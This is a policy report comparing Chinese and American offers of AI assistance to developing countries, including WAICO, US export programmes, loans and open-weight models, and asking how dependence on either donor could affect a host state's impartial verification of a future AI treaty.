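# Rival American and Chinese offers of AI assistance to developing states, and their effect on impartial verification

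## What is AI capacity building, and what would a host state have to verify?

AI capacity building is help that lets a state use, build or govern artificial intelligence. The donor is the state that provides or subsidises this help, even where its companies deliver it and charge for it. China and the United States now compete as donors. China works largely through the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that 29 states founded in July 2026. The United States subsidises exports of American technology and leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on AI supply chains.

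Both offers put foreign-built AI systems in countries that develop little AI of their own. If governments ever agree to limit AI, someone will have to check what happens in those countries too. Part of that work would fall to the host state, meaning any state with AI data centres, chips or developers on its territory. A host state that gets its AI from one of the two powers might not check both with equal care.

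### The help, and who lacks what

Capacity building usually takes four forms, of which infrastructure is the most expensive. Infrastructure includes data centres, the electricity and cables that serve them, and the specialised chips that provide compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). It also commits the recipient for the longest time, because the chips need compatible software, spare parts and people who know the equipment.

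Models and applications cost less. A ministry may rent access to a model that runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier can then change the model or cut off access. Or the ministry may use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Once the files are on a local machine, nobody can withdraw them. Training ranges from a week's seminar for officials to a doctorate. Help with rules means advice on laws, technical standards and regulators. Of the four kinds of help, it is the most closely related to verification.

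The need for AI capacity building is real, since most developing states had no large AI data centre in mid-2025. Oxford University researchers found such centres in only 32 countries, about 16 per cent of the world's states, in a count The New York Times published that June. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other firms and institutions used for AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists about 500 large AI computing clusters and puts 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and construction since then will have changed them, but only an enormous shift would alter the position of most developing states.

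Skills are harder to count. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 per cent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI tools, against 14 per cent in the global South. Auditing a data centre takes far more skill than using a chatbot, so the gap in auditing skills is probably wider. The shortages of skills and compute also worsen each other. The United Nations Development Programme, drawing on a survey of African data scientists, reported in 2024 that only 5 per cent of the continent's AI practitioners had the compute they needed.

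### What there would be to check

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep its rules, using declarations, records, instruments or visits. A host state's duties would therefore depend on the rules, which so far exist only in proposals.

One of the strictest proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that favours halting the race to superintelligence. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that went on sale in 2022) into declared, monitored facilities.

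An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster below the threshold poses little risk of a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 of them would need about three days, so an inspector who visited once a year would almost certainly miss the run.

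*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, addresses a milder kind of rule, such as one that lets developers release a powerful model widely only after someone has assessed its dangers to international security. It describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. According to the study, much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been through serious attempts to defeat it.

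Under either sort of rule, a host state would probably face four jobs.

The authority would need a register of data centres and advanced chips, showing how many chips are in the country, where they are and who owns them. It would have to update the register whenever a chip is sold, moved or scrapped. Very few companies make such chips, so an inspectorate could compare the makers' sales figures with every country's register to look for missing chips. Large sites are hard to hide because they draw tens of megawatts and need visible cooling plant. Small sites are easier to hide, since sixteen H100s fit in two servers of about 130 kilograms each, which a van could carry.

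A host state would have to check who rents computing power in its data centres, because the owner of a data centre is often not its user. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes of training data, to build a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through one in Malaysia. A chip register would not reveal this. The host state would have to make data centre operators identify their customers, much as banks do, and trace shell companies back to whoever controls them. Company registers, tax files and border records help with this, but foreign inspectors have no ordinary access to them.

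A forbidden training run may last only days, so inspectors need evidence that remains after it ends. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one method. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model parameters it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors later take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer to show which declared run each one belongs to, and recompute a small part of that run to see whether the results match. A fingerprint that fits no declared run is evidence of a hidden one. The host state would have to require the record, keep it from being altered or lost, and protect the trade secrets in it.

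Inspectors need someone to issue their visas, give them access to the site, settle disputes over what is confidential and escort them while they work. How this is done can determine whether they detect cheating. Suppose a data centre has falsified the records of one server in twenty. Inspectors who examine 60 servers picked at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the falsified records. That figure no longer holds if the escort steers them to certain halls or warns the operator the day before.

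Outsiders could do some of this verification without the host's help. Satellites can spot big construction sites, and Baker and colleagues' chip-based layers, if they worked, would report directly on how chips are used. A rich state with good intelligence services might know more about a data centre abroad than the local government does. But the host state controls customs seizures, company ownership records and legal entry to buildings, and a treaty cannot easily bypass that control.

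### The national authority

Arms control treaties usually give these duties to a single office. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, requires each member to set up a national authority as the point of contact with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. For example, a plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, reports this to its national authority, which includes it in the state's annual declaration to the Organisation. The Organisation can then send inspectors to larger producers on five days' notice. The national authority receives the inspectors, accompanies them through the plant and answers for the state if something is wrong. The Organisation is an inspectorate, an international body that checks compliance itself, but it starts from the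 declarations that national officials compile, so a plant they leave out may never receive a routine visit.

An AI treaty could copy this division of labour. The national authority would keep the register, question operators about their tenants, hold the training records and meet the inspectors. In many developing states it would be a new office with only a few staff.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

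No AI treaty with inspections is in force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that join it, but it relies on reports to a conference of the parties and gives no international inspector a right to enter a data centre. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for any stricter agreement, have so far only held talks.

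President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the visit, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called these contacts the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in 2024. She also noted that President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

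At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They use different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises a White House fact sheet, according to which the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the list of outcomes published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an "AI Dialogue" and never uses the term "super intelligence". More important for verification, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for a message, or what each side would have to tell the other.

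Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to step up contacts, prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

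A day later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim. He said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. That goes further than the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. It is also hard to see what an inspector could check to confirm it. Bessent expected the two leaders to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

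None of this limits chips, data centres or training runs, or requires anything of a third country. No treaty currently requires a host state to verify AI activity, though American export controls already involve some checks.

### What "impartial" means

Verification is impartial when the verifier is equally thorough, and equally ready to report, whichever country's firm or government it is checking. Favouring either side makes it partial. For example, a host state might have two data centres of 10,000 chips each, one run by an American company and the other by a Chinese company. If the companies swapped data centres but the chips, tenants and gaps in the paperwork at each stayed the same, an impartial national authority would still send the same people to each for the same number of days, and would need the same strength of evidence before telling the inspectorate.

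The test compares like with like, so it does not require identical treatment. An authority may spend more days at the Chinese-run site because that site has twice as many tenants, but not because doing so would please its American supplier.

A verifier can fail to look for a breach, or can find one and fail to report it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each data centre hides one breach of the same kind.

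| The national authority | Chance it finds the breach (American-run / Chinese-run) | Chance it reports a breach it has found | Chance the inspectorate hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and impartial | 80% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 72% / 72% |
| Impartial but unskilled | 5% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Partial in reporting | 80% / 80% | 90% / 30% | 72% / 24% |
| Partial in looking | 80% / 20% | 90% / 90% | 72% / 18% |

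The unskilled authority treats both companies alike but is nearly useless to everyone. A state can be impartial but lack the competence to find breaches. The partial authorities in the table catch far more cheating in total, but a treaty would still have trouble surviving them, because the American side would eventually notice that its own company's breaches were found three or four times as often as the Chinese company's.

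The two ideas overlap in one case. An authority may try equally hard at both sites and still find less at one, because its engineers trained on the other company's equipment or cannot read the language of the logs. From outside, this looks exactly like the last row of the table. The authority is impartial by the definition here, since it applies the same effort and standard of evidence to both, but it tends to miss more at one company's site. If a donor paid for the training, the donor may have caused this imbalance without anyone intending it.

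Independence is a separate matter, which concerns what the state stands to lose. If the host's hospitals and tax office rely on the American-run data centre, the host depends on the United States, and an unwelcome report about that centre could do it serious harm. It might still send the report because its law requires officials to, because they take pride in their work, or because it expects the breach to come out anyway. An independent state is not necessarily fair either, since one that takes nothing from either power can still bear a grudge against one of them. Dependence is a reason to suspect partiality, but how strong a reason depends on how governments in that position behave.

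## What does China offer?

China offers both diplomacy and construction, which create very different amounts of dependence. A state that joins an organisation in Shanghai can probably leave easily, but it will find it much harder to change supplier if its ministries keep their records in a data centre that Huawei built and it still owes a Chinese bank for the centre. The construction goes back many years, while the diplomacy on AI is recent and began with a speech.

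### Statements and resolutions, 2023 to 2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad. The initiative is a short list of principles, which state that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that developing countries should have a larger say in how the world governs it. They also state that no one should form exclusive groups or use a technological monopoly to hold others back. This last principle was probably aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before. China also promised to help developing countries, but gave no sums or dates.

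China issued the Initiative alone, but it also led the drafting of a United Nations resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which more than 140 states sponsored. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, without a vote. The United States supported the resolution, and China had co-sponsored an American one on AI that March. A spokesman for the US mission told the Associated Press that negotiations had changed the Chinese text so that it advanced the approach set out in the American resolution.

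The Assembly's resolution 78/311 encourages states to help developing countries through training, joint research, shared knowledge and transfers of technology on terms both sides accept. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that China can quote against export controls. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is a recommendation. Developing states can cite it when they ask for help, but no state has to provide any, declare a data centre or count its chips.

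Foreign Minister Wang Yi followed with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan on 25 September 2024. The plan is a Chinese programme, but it is easy to mistake for a UN one because he announced it in New York, at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted during the General Assembly's annual gathering. It has five aims, covering infrastructure, use in industry, skills, data and safety, and ten actions that China said it would take. The easiest to check was a promise to hold ten courses or seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

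China and Zambia then set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Representatives of more than 80 countries attended its first meeting, at UN headquarters on 5 December 2024. In UN usage, a "group of friends" is an informal group of diplomatic missions with a shared interest in a subject. It can coordinate speeches and draft texts, but it has no staff or budget of its own and cannot bind its members.

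Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It covers topics ranging from clean power and data centres to open-source software, technical standards and training for developing countries. Three days earlier, Washington had published its own AI Action Plan, which called for exporting American technology to allies. The Chinese plan offers much encouragement but few measures whose completion anyone could later check. Li also proposed a new international organisation that day, which proved more consequential than the plan.

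### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Plans for the organisation were vague at first. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By June 2026 the Chinese government was speeding up preparations, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported from an official press conference. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li's proposal, which is quick for a treaty organisation.

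*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Few governments would object to that aim, so WAICO's working priorities are more informative. SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies follow standardisation in China, sets them out in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

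Capacity building comes first among the priorities that SESEC lists for WAICO, through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO will also match supply with demand, so that a government that wants, say, a crop-disease model or a hospital records system can find someone to build it. That priority also covers industrial cooperation and shared open-source software. WAICO is also supposed to support the UN, for example by carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. Drafting guidelines, which Ma had put first, is not on the list.

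The matching service could be the most important of these. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and had over 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No other member has an AI industry near that size. Even if the staff in Shanghai match buyers and sellers fairly, most of the sellers will be Chinese.

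A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and may create subsidiary bodies and working groups. SESEC's summary does not cover how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The voting rules and funding will largely determine how much control China has. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a proposal, but a host government that provides most of the money can still decide which projects go ahead.

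WAICO was still being set up late in the year. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first state to ratify and, in remarks carried by the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, spoke of moving the preparations forward and getting the organisation running. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported, so China apparently keeps the official record of who has joined. By then, at least two of the 38 signatories had ratified or accepted the agreement.

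### Who has joined, and what they have agreed to

The 29 original signatories were 13 states that SESEC classes as Asian (including Russia), ten African states, four Latin American states (Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela), and Belarus and Serbia. Eight more joined within weeks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records a joint signing on 31 July with envoys from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. SESEC's list adds Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia, bringing the total to 37. In November, Guo gave the number as 38 and called all of them founding members, including those that joined after the original 29.

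SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is generous, since ordinary population figures for the 37 add up to about 3.3 billion people, or two fifths of humanity, including 1.4 billion in China. SESEC's list does not include India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or any member of the European Union or the G7. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing, so many of those represented evidently did not sign. Some signatories also take part in the American partnership.

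Which states belong to WAICO matters more for verification than how many do. Malaysia and Indonesia host data centres that an AI treaty would certainly have to cover, while Lesotho and Dominica probably host nothing that would need more than a brief register entry. SESEC observes that most members still have limited technology of their own, and asks how WAICO will combine teaching them with setting standards for them.

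None of the powers in SESEC's summary would let WAICO monitor its members, whether by requiring declarations of chips or training runs, visiting data centres, or finding that a member has broken a rule. The Council could in theory use its right to create subsidiary bodies to set up a review. But the organisation's principles include respect for national sovereignty, and states that joined for training and technology would have little reason to vote for inspectors. The comparison with the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague therefore fails, because WAICO exists to help its members rather than check them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a Moscow-based grouping of communications ministries, gives a similar list of objectives: wider cooperation, more access to AI technology and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical systems.

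### Which parts belong to the United Nations

Chinese officials present all this as support for the UN. Much of it took place in UN buildings or in front of UN officials, but only one item is an act of the UN itself.

| Part of the offer | What it is | Part of the UN? |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government statement | No |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | General Assembly recommendation | Yes |
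| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | Chinese government programme | No |
| Group of Friends, December 2024 | Informal group of missions to the UN | No, though it meets at the UN |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Chinese government plan | No |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Organisation with its own treaty | No |
| Eight-part action plan and training pledge, July 2026 | Chinese government plan and promise | No |

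Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing. According to Xinhua, he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence lent WAICO respectability but did not change its legal status. To become a UN specialised agency like the World Health Organization, it would need a formal agreement approved by the General Assembly. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

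WAICO is outside the UN, so developing states lose the General Assembly's oversight of its budget and staff. It answers to its Council, meets in Shanghai, in its largest member, China, and will presumably hire many people there. Being outside the UN is not a great defect in itself, since the chemical weapons inspectorate is also outside the UN and works with it under an agreement.

### Training

China issued an eight-part action plan in July 2026, around the time of WAICO's launch. China Economic Review reports that Xi also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years.

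That comes to 1,000 places a year. If they all went to the other 37 members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year. If they were spread over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight. When Xi met African leaders in September 2024, he promised their countries alone 60,000 training places of all kinds over three years, so the AI pledge is small by China's own standards. It might still make a difference to a national authority with a handful of staff, which could send all of them on a course within a year.

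How much participants would learn depends on the kind of training, since a "place" could mean a week of lectures or a two-year master's degree. The courses so far have been short. Officials from several dozen countries attended a workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, and another group came to Beijing in May 2025. Whether China met its target of ten by the end of that year depends partly on what counts as a course. Its Ministry of Commerce has for years run hundreds of short courses a year for foreign officials, and could easily turn a seminar on digital government into one on AI. Universities also take part. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) describes a forum at the July conference that brought together members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network. A forum is easier to hold than a course, and attendance figures for either are weak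 evidence of what participants could do afterwards.

Chinese companies may train more people than the Chinese government does. Huawei said in 2025 that it would train 30,000 AI professionals in Malaysia over three years, which is ten times as many per year as Xi pledged for the whole developing world. Such corporate programmes mostly teach people to use the company's own products, and a "trained professional" may be a student with an online certificate. But someone who has learned to run Huawei's cloud software has a practical reason to recommend it to their next employer.

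### Data centres, cloud services and loans

Infrastructure such as data centres is the part of China's offer that a country would find hardest to give up, and it has the least to do with the recent diplomacy. In April 2019 the government of Kenya, an original signatory of the WAICO agreement, agreed with Huawei on a data centre and "smart city" systems at Konza, a planned technology town about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. The price was 17.5 billion shillings, then around $170 million, and Reuters reported that the project would have concessional finance, meaning a loan on easier terms than the market's.

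Loans of this kind usually come from the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank. It often charges about 2 per cent a year and allows 15 or 20 years for repayment. It usually also requires a Chinese contractor and at least half of the purchases to come from China. An American or European company therefore has little chance of winning the work, whatever it charges.

Kenya got a state-owned national data centre, which many of its neighbours lack. But it ordered the centre for government records and online services more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and servers for that purpose are of little use for training large models. To add serious AI capacity, Kenya would have to buy specialised chips. It could look for them anywhere, but new machines would have to work with the centre's existing power supply, cooling and management software, and the engineers who know those systems best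 learned on Huawei's equipment.

The public often cannot see what a government has promised in return for such a loan. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and 24 developing countries. Every contract in the sample from after 2014 had a far-reaching confidentiality clause. Four of the eight contracts from the China Development Bank, another state lender, let the bank declare the borrower in default if it acted against the interests of a Chinese entity. The study is not about AI, but a host state with such a default clause would have to ask its lawyers whether reporting a Chinese company to an inspectorate could put it in default.

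Malaysia, also an original signatory, is richer than Kenya and needs Chinese credit less. Alibaba opened its third data centre in the country in July 2025 as a commercial investment, to sell cloud services. Chinese AI hardware was more sensitive. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. Bloomberg, which had seen the speech, reported that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

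A lasting chip shortage lay behind the episode, whatever the diplomatic reasons for the retreat. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Kessler had an interest in showing that his controls worked, and Huawei has since released newer chips. Still, China could spare few chips for other countries while its own companies were waiting for them. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives went there to rent servers with American chips, so at that point Malaysia was giving a Chinese company at least as much help with computing as it was getting from China.

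### Open-weight models

Chinese companies seem to have delivered AI most widely through open-weight models, the form that costs them least to give away. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi are all open-weight, and users pay no fee for each use. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, now holds more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, which are versions that people have adapted and uploaded. Google's models come second with 83,000.

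Those numbers overstate the use of Chinese models in developing countries, because anybody anywhere can upload a derivative and some derivatives are only compressed copies. They also understate it, because a ministry or bank that adapts a model for its own use may never upload the result. Munga, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, is more persuasive when she describes what particular developers did and why.

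Sunbird AI, a non-profit organisation in Kampala, Uganda, built a language model called Sunflower for the country's many languages, most of which large commercial models handle badly. It adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3, since training a model of that size from scratch would have been far beyond its means. For newer work Sunbird turned to Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. According to Munga, the smaller versions of Gemma cost about as much to adapt as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on a phone and can learn to handle speech as well as text, which is useful where many people cannot read.

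AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that builds models for South-East Asian languages, made the opposite move: it had based earlier models on American ones from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen. In both cases engineers compared the available models and chose one that suited the job. Munga likewise argues that African developers are "choosing what China offers" and would take an American product if it served them better.

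This makes open-weight models an odd kind of aid. The Chinese government encourages their release, and SESEC lists open-source cooperation among WAICO's priorities, but a private company developed the models and nobody in Kampala had to sign an agreement. Alibaba cannot take back a model that Sunbird has already downloaded. It could stop publishing new ones or keep the best for paying customers, which would hurt users who had grown used to free upgrades. Even so, a government that relies on Qwen is much freer to displease Beijing than one that relies on a Chinese bank and a maintenance contract. The drawback for verification is that a free model comes with no electricity, chips or trained officials, so the host state is no better able to inspect a data centre than it was before.

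### Why China does it, and what others think it gets

Xi said at the launch of WAICO that China was answering the call of the Global South and bringing countries together on AI. Guo added in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for those countries, so that all could share the benefits. Chinese officials probably mean this, at least in part. Developing states did ask for help, and many of them sponsored a UN resolution calling for it.

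Other motives could explain the same facts. Chinese AI companies need foreign customers. American export controls shut China out of the best chips, so it benefits when other governments publicly oppose "exclusive groups". China also wants a leading part in world politics, and hosting an organisation with 38 signatories helps it gain one.

Critics focus mostly on standards, the technical rules for what equipment must do and how systems fit together. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to the Belt and Road's and leaves open whether its open membership will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Such standards could spread without any pressure, because a small regulator with no AI engineers will often copy an existing standard and tend to choose the one its suppliers and teachers use. The Financial Times described something like this in 2019, when Chinese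 companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt that agency's standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own.

The critics' prediction about WAICO is plausible, but it can't be tested yet because the organisation has barely begun to work. The earlier steps give mixed evidence. China put its own language about a non-discriminatory business environment into the 2024 resolution, but American diplomats also shaped the text and were content with the result. Where users can switch easily, as Sunbird did, starting with Chinese technology does not determine what they use later. The critics' case is stronger for data centres, where switching is slow and expensive.

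Recipient governments talk less about standards than about access and status. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, told the Shanghai conference that he appreciated China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI worldwide. He sent his deputy prime minister, who is also minister of artificial intelligence, to sign. A government that was never invited to the small meetings where rich countries discuss AI gains something from a vote in the Council even before the organisation does anything. Zambia has co-chaired a UN group that more than 80 countries attended.

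Governments also cite control over their own data as a gain. When Senegal opened a national data centre near Dakar in June 2021, with a Chinese loan and with equipment and technical help from Huawei, President Macky Sall ordered the state to move all its data and platforms there from servers abroad, in the name of digital sovereignty. He had a point, because Senegalese officials and courts can enter a building near Dakar, as they could not with a server in Europe or America, and a national authority would need that access. Critics nonetheless found it strange to seek sovereignty from Huawei, and Senegal still depends on a Chinese company to keep the machines running.

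## What does the United States offer?

The American offer has changed more than China's. In 2024 it was mostly aid, which the State Department and large AI companies planned to give together. Since 2025 the government has mostly promoted exports of American AI, and it uses aid money mainly where that secures supplies or wins customers away from China.

### From aid to exports

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states co-sponsored it. The resolution, 78/265, calls for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and encourages governments to help developing countries get access to it and learn to use it. Like the Chinese-led resolution that followed in July, it covers only civilian AI and does not oblige anyone to provide funding.

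Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in New York on 23 September 2024, two days before Wang Yi presented China's action plan in the same city. Its members were the State Department and eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Together they committed more than $100 million and planned to give developing countries access to models and computing credits, train technical staff and help build local datasets. A computing credit lets the recipient use a company's cloud free up to a set amount, so part of the contribution was the companies' own products.

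The Biden administration also planned to limit how many advanced chips most developing countries could buy. Its "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have capped exports to more than 100 countries, including India and Kenya. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

By then most of the aid had gone. President Trump froze foreign development aid on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained. USAID had adopted a ten-year digital policy the year before, and little of it can have survived. At a public meeting in 2026, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official who helps run foreign assistance, said that the reforms had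 moved aid out of a separate agency so that diplomats could use it as one of their tools (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*). The partnership with the eight companies appears to have lapsed without a formal end.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. It gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" AI packages, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Commerce announced the programme on the ninetieth day but did not invite proposals until 1 April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Even so, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the programme America's "signature AI diplomacy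 initiative", as quoted in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives the programme two purposes, neither of which is development: to extend American leadership in AI, and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

Companies apply in consortia, and each consortium must cover five layers. If a health ministry wanted software that reads chest X-rays, the first layer would be the hardware or cloud service that everything runs on. The second would be the tools that gather and label the images, and the third would be the AI model. The fourth would be security, which should keep patients' records from leaking, and the fifth would be the application that a doctor opens.

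Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* gives examples of companies that could supply these layers, such as Nvidia for chips and OpenAI for models. The examples include all eight companies from Blinken's partnership, so companies that planned to give computing credits away in 2024 could now get the government's help in selling computing power.

An American company must lead each consortium. Commerce expects at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value to come from the United States, and Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. Foreign companies may join unless they come from a "country of concern", chiefly China. Consortia may not offer Chinese open-weight models either. That excludes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. Sunflower, Sunbird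 AI's model for Uganda's languages, would therefore probably not qualify.

A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only with special permission, and only in its own country. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented this exception in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes it as proof that American technology builds up other countries' AI industries. That may be true of India or France, but most developing states have no company that could supply a model or run a large data centre, so their firms are more likely to join as local partners that install and maintain the equipment.

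### What a consortium gains

If Commerce designates a package, American diplomats will show it to foreign buyers as part of a "menu". The consortium may also get introductions to foreign governments, priority when it applies for export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The call for proposals states that designation does not guarantee a licence, loan or sale.

Faster licensing matters because a company that waits months for a licence can lose the customer. Commerce must approve exports of advanced chips to many countries, and the number has grown. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a rule that requires licences for five more countries.

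The credit would come from two federal bodies. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. The Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in private projects abroad and insures investors against war, expropriation and currency problems. This support can lower a buyer's interest rate, but seldom to about 2 per cent, the rate on the Chinese loans. The Export-Import Bank generally follows an agreement among rich countries that sets minimum interest rates on export credit. China has never joined that agreement, and the American bank can depart from its terms in some cases to compete.

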